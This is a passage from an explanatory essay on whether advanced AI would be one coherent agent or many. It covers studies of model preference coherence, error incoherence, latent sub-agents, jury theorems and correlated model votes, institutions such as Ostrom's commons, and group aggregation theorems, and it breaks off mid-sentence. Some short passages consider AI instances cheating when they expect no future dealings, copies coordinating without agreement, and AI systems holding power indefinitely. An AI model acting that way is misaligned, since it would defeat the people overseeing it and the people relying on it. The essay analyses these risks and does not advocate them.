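- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to the choices of seven recent models in each of four subject areas. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of choices that the fitting had not used. This partly answers Bales's worry that an observer can fit utilities to anything. But as the title says, the preferences failed to work as incentives.
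- *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found almost no cycles. However, the models' preference between two options could change when a third became available, which should not happen if each option has a fixed value.
- *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on sets of moral dilemmas. A single order of moral principles fitted 60% of the sets, but the models followed that order decisively in only 13%. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one order.

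*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the single-ranking view. Chawla, Thompson and Young asked seven downloadable models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might kill. If one noisy ranking produced the answers, a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C only 60% of the time fails this test, even though its preferences don't form a cycle. The models failed much more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same.

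Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself, a view they call a "parliament of thoughts". Suppose a model picks at random among three rankings: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one ranking did. For the runaway car, describing one model's choices took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while describing those of a crowd of human respondents took between two and three.

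But the same method found about four rankings of isotope half-lives in one model. Half-lives are facts, so those rankings are presumably different ways of guessing, and some of the moral rankings may be no more than that. In terms of the four tests, the inconsistency could be in the model's beliefs as easily as in its goals. The number of rankings also varied a lot. In Gemma 4 31B, one of the largest models in the study, the method found only one ranking for three of the four subjects, but about three for jokes.

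The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Mazeika and colleagues counted outright preference cycles, which are rare in large models, while Chawla and colleagues applied a stricter test to fairly small ones. A single ranking seems to summarise well what a capable model will choose, and it does so better as models improve, but it may not accurately describe how the model chooses. The summary matters more for predicting behaviour, as long as the behaviour is a choice between two options.

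### Random and systematic errors

Most work takes many steps, and a model with consistent preferences may still carry them out badly. In an essay on what he calls the hot mess theory, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argues that this problem gets worse with intelligence. He points out that people who fear a superintelligence with the wrong goal assume it would be extremely coherent as well as extremely clever. Humans, apparently the cleverest animals, change their minds and sabotage their own plans.

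To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein asked four acquaintances to list animals and other organisms, well-known people, organisations and AI models, 60 in all. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence. Six others ranked it by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well one fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour. Neither group knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

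Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study, and its results are only weak evidence. The judges were a small group of scientists with similar backgrounds who knew the author, and they disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. A crow may be just as coherent as a sea anemone, but its plans are harder for people to follow. The same could be true of a large company or an advanced AI.

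Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose two models each estimate the length of a 100-metre bridge four times.

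| | Estimates (metres) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 109, 111, 109, 111 | 110 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| Model B | 90, 110, 92, 112 | 101 | 1 | 101 | 102 | 99% |

The models are about equally inaccurate. Model A reliably gives the wrong answer, much as an agent with the wrong goal would reliably pursue it, while Model B's answers are inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues call the measure in the last column "error-incoherence". They calculated versions of it for science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, mostly from at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

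The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues is that the random share of error rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for all the models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones had a higher random share, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because harder questions need more reasoning.

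The results for model size are less clear. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer systematic errors (bias) and fewer random ones (variance). As the models grew, the random share of error fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

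Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steadily pursuing a wrong goal. A critic argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that their measure of incoherence, the share of error that is random, doesn't measure how large the errors are. A model with tiny errors, nearly all of them random, would count as highly incoherent even though it did almost exactly what it aimed to do, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The critic adds that the paper more or less assumes that models don't deceive their developers.

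The first objection is right, and it limits what the measure can show about unified agency. Error-incoherence describes a model's mistakes on tasks with a known correct answer, whereas coherence in decision theory describes how all its choices fit together. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and that they would expect systematic error to dominate as models improved if developers rewarded the wrong thing in training. Since these tests, models have become able to finish much longer tasks, so they must be getting better at avoiding or correcting random errors. Still, the finding on length is a good reason not to infer from a model's consistent answers to one-line questions that it would steadily pursue a goal for days.

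### A network as a pool of agents

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) proposes a mathematical theory of how one network could contain several agents. The paper was presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its third author, Richard Ngo, also criticised Drexler's services model.

In their theory, an agent is a set of probabilities over possible outcomes, such as the next word a model might write. An agent favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability, and its utility for an outcome *o* is the logarithm of that probability. This matches the way developers train language models, which is to raise the log-probability of real text. Several component agents combine by multiplication:

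P(*o*) = (1/Z) × P₁(*o*)^β₁ × P₂(*o*)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(*o*)^βₙ

The weights β set each component's influence and add up to one, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities also add up to one.

Suppose two components with equal weights are choosing among three replies. Both give 90% to reply C. The first gives 9% to A and 1% to B, and the second does the reverse. The formula gives A and B about 3% each and C about 94%. Each component's expected utility, by its own measure, rises from about −0.36 to −0.32. Both gain because the probability of C, which they both prefer, rises by enough to outweigh the lower probability of the reply that each favours more than the other does. Lee and colleagues ask when every component can gain in this way, because such a combination should be stable.

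They prove that it can happen with three or more outcomes but never with two. With two outcomes, the combined probability falls between the two components' probabilities, which moves at least one component away from the outcome it favours. It also can't happen if the network averages the components' probabilities, which is equivalent to picking a component at random and using its probabilities. Some sets of components are incompatible whatever their weights.

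Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after a villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. Some users have observed that after a model is trained to be helpful, the opposite behaviour can become easier to draw out. According to the theory, if training gives a benevolent component enough extra weight while keeping the model's overall behaviour close to what it was, some opposing component must also gain weight to compensate. Lee and colleagues also prove that, at least for small changes, deliberately bringing out the opposing component and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening the benevolent one does.

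This result is about an idealised mathematical model, and its components need not correspond to any circuit or personality in a real network. Another theorem shows that any agent can be split into any number of different components, so being able to describe a network as many agents is no evidence that it is many agents. The theory is more useful for working out which coalitions could hold together, if researchers find some other way to identify the members.

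### What counts as one AI?

So far "a model" has stood for one thing, but these studies measured several different things. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit takes up the difficulty in *The Pando Problem* (2025). Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah that grow from one root system. Someone can cut down one trunk without felling the rest, so each is in some sense a tree, but the grove is also a single organism. Kulveit thinks that AI systems are at least as hard to count, and lists several candidates for "one AI":

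- **The instance:** the particular copy in one conversation, which may last only minutes.
- **The weights:** the trained network from which every instance of a model runs.
- **The model family:** successive versions that share a name and much of their personality.
- **The character:** the personality the model presents, such as "Claude". One set of weights can support many characters, and developers could probably recreate a character by training a different network on enough examples of it.
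- **All of them together:** AI systems from different companies, which learn from similar data and may push the world in the same direction without any agreement.

In a human being, body, memory and character normally stay together, so nobody has to ask which of them did something. In Kulveit's view, people who assume the same of AI make two opposite mistakes. They expect too much consistency from a character that may change with the conversation, and they overlook how easily separate instances might act together. Kulveit illustrates the second mistake by suggesting that readers hold a toothpick in each hand and make them fence. A real fight is hard because the person holding the toothpicks knows what both hands are about to do.

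The question also matters for legal liability. The law article *How to Count AIs* starts from the question "Which AI Did It?" and notes that a "single" AI agent is often a group of instances running on several different models. A court that holds only the instance responsible may find that it no longer exists.

The choice of unit also changes what the evidence on coherence means. Kim and colleagues found debates within single instances. Mazeika and colleagues pooled answers from many separate runs, so their rankings describe the weights. The hot mess experiments measured variance as disagreement between separate attempts at the same task. If half of a model's instances steadily pursued one wrong result and the other half steadily pursued another, measured incoherence would be high even though every instance was acting as a unified agent.

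Another candidate is the fleet of all the instances a company runs at once, which could be more consistent than its individual members. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts by o4-mini at the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. Four instances of Model B that pooled their estimates of the bridge would get 101 metres, which is nearly right, but four instances of Model A would still get 110. Pooling therefore reduces the errors that make a fleet look like a crowd, but not the errors that all its members share. It works only where instances can compare answers before any of them acts, and many actions are hard to undo.

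## How do human institutions solve problems that no member could solve?

Pooling answers cannot remove errors that all the contributors share, whether they are members of a jury or committee or instances of one AI model. But human groups have combined more knowledge than any one member could hold, and have sustained cooperation for centuries among people with different goals. Both achievements bear on whether advanced AI has to be a single agent.

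### When is a majority wiser than its members?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote gives the correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability, greater than one half, of picking the correct one. The votes are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

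With three members, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

M = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three members vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 11 such members the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%, although no individual member knows any more than in the smaller groups. The effect reverses when members are right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

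Independence is the condition that is hard to meet. A secret ballot stops members from influencing one another's votes, but it doesn't make the votes independent, because they still have common causes. Jurors hear the same witnesses, so one convincing liar can mislead all of them. A shared language, shared assumptions or the heat of the courtroom may also affect all their votes.

*Unanimously Bullish*, a paper on AI stock-picking, includes a simple model of such votes. On any one question, all members have the same chance of being right and vote independently. That chance averages 60% across questions, but it varies because some questions are more misleading than others. The correlation ρ between members' votes is 0 if the chance never varies, and 1 if the members are always either all correct or all wrong. The table shows how often the majority is right.

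| Members | Independent votes | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 63% |
| 11 | 75% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 67% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | about 67% |

With correlated votes, accuracy levels off at about 67% because a very large group gets a question right only if its typical member is more likely than not to get it right. In this example, that is true of about 67% of questions. On the rest, adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent votes, which for *n* votes with correlation ρ is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.2, 101 votes are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and adding more votes can't raise that number above five.

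Opinion leaders are a common source of correlation between votes. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, cite a 1989 proof that a single highly influential source can cap a group's accuracy however large the group becomes. In their own model, voters start out knowing nothing and repeatedly copy, or sometimes defy, the people they meet, including a few leaders who never change their minds. The majority can end up less accurate than if every voter had listened only to the leaders. In simulations, networks built around a few well-connected hubs produced more correlated votes and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mainly influenced their neighbours.

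Negative correlation between members' errors can also help, since when one member is wrong, another is more likely to be right. A group's reliability therefore depends on how its members' errors are related as well as on its size. The theorem covers only choices between two options, one of which is correct, and Condorcet himself found that majority preferences can be inconsistent when there are three.

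### Prices, and why firms exist

A vote pools opinions on a question already put to everyone, but much useful knowledge is not an answer to any such question. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) drew attention to what people know about their own time and place, such as which machine is idle, which ship is about to sail half empty, or where there is surplus stock. A central planner who relies on statistics loses most of this knowledge, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality. The people on the spot have it but don't know what is happening elsewhere, so they need some way to coordinate their decisions.

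In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, and its price rises. A company that makes cans now has a reason to use less tin or switch to another material, and it doesn't need to know which event occurred. If it switches, it raises the price of the substitute, so other users of the substitute economise too, and the effects spread through the economy. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. Nobody has all the information that would, in principle, let a single mind work out a similar result.

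Hayek did not claim these adjustments are perfect, and prices leave some things out. If a tin smelter pays nothing for the smoke it releases, the price of tin will not reflect the damage to the smelter's neighbours. Prices also respond more to a rich person's slight wish than to a poor person's urgent need. A market can therefore use scattered knowledge very well and still produce an outcome that few people want.

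Prices coordinate people well, yet much work takes place inside planned organisations. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) observed that a worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because a manager orders it, not because the second department has offered a higher price. He explained this by the costs of using the market. People have to find out what the prices are, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange.

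A business may also want someone's labour for the next five years without knowing what it will need done in the third year. It therefore offers an employment contract, which replaces a long series of smaller agreements with a single one in which the worker accepts instructions, within certain limits, in return for pay.

Coase also asked why the whole economy is not one big firm. As a firm grows, each additional activity may cost more to organise, and its managers make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. Some people may also prefer to work for a small firm and ask a large one for higher pay. A firm therefore tends to grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. Coase expected management to become harder as a firm's activities spread over a wider area or became more varied, or as prices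 changed more often.

So a market economy contains many small planned economies that trade with one another, and the boundary between planning and trade shifts with the costs of each. Miller and Drexler expected the same mixture in computer programs, predicting islands of central direction in a sea of trade.

### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

Some teams use their members' knowledge much better than others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley and four colleagues tested whether this is a general ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, general intelligence. Woolley and her colleagues looked for a similar factor in 192 groups containing 699 people.

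In the first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for only 18%. Each group then played draughts against a computer. The groups' *c* scores correlated with their results at 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

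A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, found much the same structure using an architectural design problem as the final test. Individual intelligence predicted how well people did when they worked on the problem alone, but members' average intelligence did not significantly predict how well groups did. Groups scored higher on *c* when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test.

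This use of "collective intelligence" differs from the one defined earlier. Woolley and colleagues measured whether the same groups do well across many tasks, but a group could have a high *c* score and still do worse than its best member would have done alone. Their finding therefore gives little information about whether the tasks needed a group.

Critics doubt that the factor exists. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. They also suspected that participants who hardly tried had inflated the correlations, since a group that makes little effort does badly on every task. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta published three studies in which members' average IQ explained around 80% of the differences between groups, according to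 Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) in *High-performing teams*. If that is right, a group's intelligence depends mostly on how intelligent its members are.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together predicted its score best, followed by its members' individual skill and then the group's composition. The sample is large, but Woolley co-wrote the paper, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro note that the analysis included only the team's own studies and left out published tests by others, most of which had contrary results.

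In their review *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found that every attempt by independent researchers to reproduce the factor had partly or completely failed, while every attempt involving Woolley or her associates had succeeded. They also estimated that around 80% of the studies were too small to detect the main correlations reliably. Woolley and her colleagues have since refined the claim. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) found that a hierarchical model with three factors fitted the 22 studies well, and the paper's full title names collective memory, attention and reasoning.

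It is therefore unsettled whether a group has anything like an IQ. It seems safer to say that the way a group works affects how much it gets from its members. For example, committees often spend their time discussing what everyone already knows, and researchers have since looked for the same weakness in groups of AI agents.

### Knowledge that builds up over generations

The groups in these experiments lasted a few hours. Over centuries people can do much more, because each generation inherits techniques from the last and sometimes improves them. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture.

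A tradition can produce techniques that nobody who uses them fully understands. Joseph Henrich's example, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is bitter manioc, a root crop that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling the roots would be enough to remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide would slowly poison the family over many years. Someone who tried skipping the other steps would probably conclude that they were unnecessary. The safe method has survived because people copy their elders even when they can see no reason for a step.

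Copying also loses information. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich modelled a population in which everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. The change in average skill per generation is:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here α measures how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, β measures how much learners vary, and *N* is the number of learners. A larger population is more likely to include an exceptionally good learner. For an easy skill with α = 7β, a population of more than about 620 will get better at it over time. For a harder skill with α = 9β, the threshold is about 4,550. A population of 4,000 would therefore get better at the easy skill and gradually lose the harder one.

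Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at least 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people, and their tools were among the simplest anthropologists have recorded, with no bone tools or fish hooks. But older archaeological layers contain bone tools, and fish bones disappear from the record a little under 4,000 years ago. Henrich argued that a population that small and isolated could not maintain its more difficult skills.

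Other researchers, including Dwight Read and Krist Vaesen, dispute this. Among hunter-gatherers, the complexity of tools seems to depend more on the environment than on population size, and the Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. Archaeologists cannot easily tell whether people forgot how to make a tool or stopped wanting it, and one island's history can't settle the dispute.

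The general idea has somewhat more support from evidence elsewhere. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) designed a computer game in which players in groups of 2 to 16 could copy one another's designs for an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups were better at preserving the net. Population size probably matters to cumulative culture, even if it does not explain the Tasmanian case.

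### How people cooperate without a common goal

Trade and teaching both give people opportunities to cheat. A buyer can refuse to pay, and an apprentice can leave with the master's secrets. Goodwill prevents some cheating, but people also cooperate with strangers and rivals.

One reason members cooperate is that they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two traders can each be honest or cheat. If both are honest they gain 3 each, and if both cheat they gain 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the victim nothing. In a single exchange, a trader gains more by cheating, whatever the other does. But suppose that after each exchange they will meet again with probability *w*, and that once either has cheated, both cheat from then on. With a partner who starts out honest, an honest trader can expect 3 / (1 − *w*) in total, and a cheat 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*). Honesty therefore gains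 at least as much as cheating when *w* is at least one half. For example, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14 when *w* is 90%, but 3.75 and 5.25 when it is 20%.

Two traders who expect to deal with each other again can cooperate without caring about each other or wanting the same things. But repeated dealing doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each expects the other to cheat, each does best by cheating, and this can continue indefinitely.

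Reputation can keep people honest even if they may never meet again, because a cheat loses business with everyone who hears about it. The economic historian Avner Greif (1989) found an example in the letters of eleventh-century Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean. In Greif's account, the merchants had to entrust goods to agents in distant ports, so they shared news about dishonest agents and collectively refused to hire them. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie later argued that the merchants relied on courts more than Greif had suggested. Communities probably use both reputation and courts, and courts also need witnesses and records.

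Some people will also pay to punish a cheat even when they gain nothing by it. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) put 240 students in groups of four and gave each of them 20 units of money. Every unit a student put into a common pot returned 0.4 units to each of the four. If everyone contributed everything, each ended with 32 units, but a student who kept everything while the other three contributed ended with 44. In some rounds, students could then pay one unit to take three from another member. The groups changed every round, so a punisher could not benefit if the target behaved better later. Students still paid to punish, and their targets were mostly members who had contributed little. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't.

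Punishment can maintain any behaviour that people are willing to enforce, including bad behaviour. When Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities around the world, participants in some places also punished people who had contributed more than they had, and cooperation there improved much less.

### Ostrom's rules for a commons

A shared pasture gives every herder a reason to add another cow, but everyone loses if they all do. For a long time the usual advice was to divide the land among private owners or put the state in charge. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that some communities had managed their commons for centuries without doing either.

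One of Ostrom's cases is Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. Families there own their fields but share the high summer pasture. Since 1517 a village rule has let each family graze only as many cows on the pasture as it can feed through the winter. Winter hay comes from a family's own land, so nobody can overload the pasture with animals bought for the summer, and neighbours can easily see who has broken the rule. A local official fines offenders and keeps half of each fine, which gives the official a good reason to look for them. The villagers decide on the rules together.

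Ostrom compared long-lasting arrangements like this one with others that had failed, and drew out eight design principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most of the people under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors are themselves users or answer to the users.
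5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Higher authorities accept the community's right to make its own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, with rules at each level.

The herders of Törbel need to share only one purpose, keeping the pasture usable. Each family wants more milk for itself. On the four tests of unity, the village has a modest central authority that enforces a few rules, and its members sacrifice little, since most families gain from keeping the rules as long as others do.

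Later research has largely supported the principles. Michael Cox and colleagues (2010) reviewed 91 studies and found good evidence for them, but recommended splitting three of the eight into more precise parts. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016) compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and found that the importance of each principle depended on the kind of resource. Most of the evidence compares existing communities, so some may have succeeded for other reasons, such as trust that predated the rules. The cases are also mainly small and local, and a village can monitor grazing more easily than the world can monitor carbon dioxide emissions.

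### Appropriateness without shared values

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a more general account of how societies hold together. They argue that people mostly act by asking, usually without noticing, what a person like them does in a situation like this one, rather than by calculating the best action from a set of values. For example, someone with no theory of humour can still tell that a joke that suits a party would be out of place at a funeral.

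In this account, norms rest on patterns of approval and disapproval. People learn what earns a smile, a frown or a fine in each setting, and help maintain the pattern by reacting to others in the same way. Norms can differ between groups, and they can change without anybody having discovered a moral truth. A society therefore does not need its members to agree on what is ultimately good. Catholics, Muslims and atheists can live on the same street, obey the same traffic rules and buy from one another's shops.

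Leibo and colleagues take this further in a 2025 essay that compares society to a patchwork quilt. They think disagreement about values is permanent, however well and however long people reason, and that the practical task is to keep it from turning into destructive conflict. If they are right, no single set of values is correct for everyone, so building an AI with the correct values is a badly posed goal.

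The account fits Törbel and the medieval merchants well, but it fits less well when norms are stable and terrible. Slave-owning societies also had firm views on appropriate behaviour and punished people who defied them. Abolitionists could appeal to other norms in the same society, such as religious ones, but many thought they were appealing to something better than custom. The street may also depend on more shared values than it seems to, since nearly everyone on it dislikes being robbed. Finally, norms restrain people who have something to lose from disapproval, so they are less reliable when one party has become powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

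### What carries over to AI

The mathematics of pooling applies directly to AI, and the results so far are discouraging. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges of the same ability. These judgments are partly a matter of opinion, but other tests show the same problem.

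*Unanimously Bullish* nearly repeats the three-member example with real models. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made calls on the same stocks on the same dates, and each was right about 60% of the time. If their votes had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time, but the correlation was 0.96 and the majority was right 59.9% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

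These were different models, largely from different companies. Copies of one model would presumably be even more alike. Human votes are correlated too, but people naturally differ in upbringing, training and experience, while an AI developer has to create such variety deliberately.

Hayek's argument applies to AI agents that work in different places, because each sees details that the others do not. But it is a weaker argument for leaving decisions with them than with people, because an AI agent can send a complete record of what it has seen, while a shopkeeper can't transmit thirty years of knowledge about customers to a ministry. A central system would still have to work out which details matter, and knowledge of what people want would still be dispersed among them. By Coase's reasoning, firms should grow if AI lowers the cost of internal management faster than the cost of trade. Distance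 and variety, two of the limits he expected on firms' size, should also be smaller obstacles to an AI manager.

Cumulative culture changes more when the learners are AI models. People have to teach each other what they know, and much knowledge is lost when its owner dies. A developer can copy a trained model exactly, so a few copies can preserve a skill that would otherwise need thousands of human learners. In Henrich's formula, exact copying reduces both α, the loss from one generation to the next, and β, the variation between learners, to zero, so skills neither degrade nor improve. New knowledge has to come from further training, different experiences or deliberate experiments.

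The arguments for cooperation depend on which unit counts as one AI. A Törbel family expected its grandchildren to use the same pasture, but an AI instance that ends with its task has no next round. If it cared only about its own results, *w* would be zero and it would gain by cheating. Concern for the model, the company or later instances could give it a stake in the future, but designers would have to make sure that it did. Reputation also depends on a lasting identity. A medieval agent could not easily take on a new identity after cheating a merchant, but an operator can close one AI agent's account and open another in minutes. Ostrom's first principle, knowing who is a member, therefore takes deliberate work online, perhaps with registered identities and owners who are liable for their agents' debts.

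Monitoring, by contrast, could be easier among AI agents than among people. An operator can record everything an agent sends and receives, and can test the same model thousands of times before trusting it.

Some of what makes norms work among people carries over to AI systems. Language models learn from an enormous record of people praising and criticising one another, so they can predict much of what people consider appropriate in different settings, and groups of them can form new conventions. But they may not have a person's reasons to follow norms. A person who breaks one may lose friends, income or freedom, and no one can escape the consequences, or impose them on others, for longer than a lifetime. Death also ends the power of tyrants and monopolists and passes authority to people with different ideas. An AI system could hold power indefinitely if developers kept copying and running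 it.

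## When does a group become a single agent?

Prices and grazing rules let people cooperate while each keeps their own aims. Some groups go further and form goals and beliefs of their own, as companies and courts arguably do. If AI agents could always form such groups, and gained by it, an economy of many AI systems might be only a stage on the way to a unified agent. Economists and philosophers have proved that some natural ways of combining people's views produce contradictions, but several AI researchers think sufficiently capable agents would find better ways.

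### Two ways for a group to contradict itself

Condorcet's problem with three options needs only three voters. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), they rank the options as follows:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter has a sensible ranking. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the group first votes between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with C against A, the final winner is B.

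The economist Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, asked whether any other procedure would do better. He proved that when there are at least three options and two voters, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any consistent rankings the members might have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
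- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.
- No single member's preferences always prevail.

The political scientist William Riker took this to show that government by the will of the people is an illusion. Others reply that Arrow's conditions were too strict, particularly the one that let the group use only rankings. Arrow imposed it because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. A group that can make such comparisons has more ways to combine its members' preferences.

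Majorities can also contradict themselves on questions of fact. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court that must find a defendant liable if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges vote:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
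| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant wins if the court votes only on liability, but loses if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from the results.

The same thing can happen gradually. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, a majority may well vote against cutting other spending, although the earlier decisions more or less require those cuts.

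List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, count all members equally, decide every proposition by the same rule, and always produce consistent results. They explained in a 2004 sequel that they needed a separate proof because Arrow's theorem does not apply straightforwardly to linked yes-or-no questions.

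A group has to choose between following its members on every issue and being consistent. This doesn't rule out group agents, because a group can be consistent if it stops deciding each issue by simple majority. It might vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, or it might keep the majority's conclusion and overrule the majority on one premise.

A group that keeps its judgments consistent can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so each opposes the sacrifice. Yet every premise has a two-to-one majority, so if the company accepts the majority view on each premise and reasons from there, it adopts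 a plan that no worker supports. This is a good reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right, since nobody could work out the company's view of the plan just by asking each worker whether they support it.

List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting avoids the contradiction if the members can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Instances of one AI model that differed only in how cautious they were might meet this condition, but agents with different training and different owners are less likely to.

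### The case for merging

Arrow's group could use only rankings. Another economist, John Harsanyi, let the group use the strength of preferences as well, and in 1955 reached a much more encouraging result. Suppose that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that they all assign the same probabilities to events. If the group also respects its members' unanimous preferences, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

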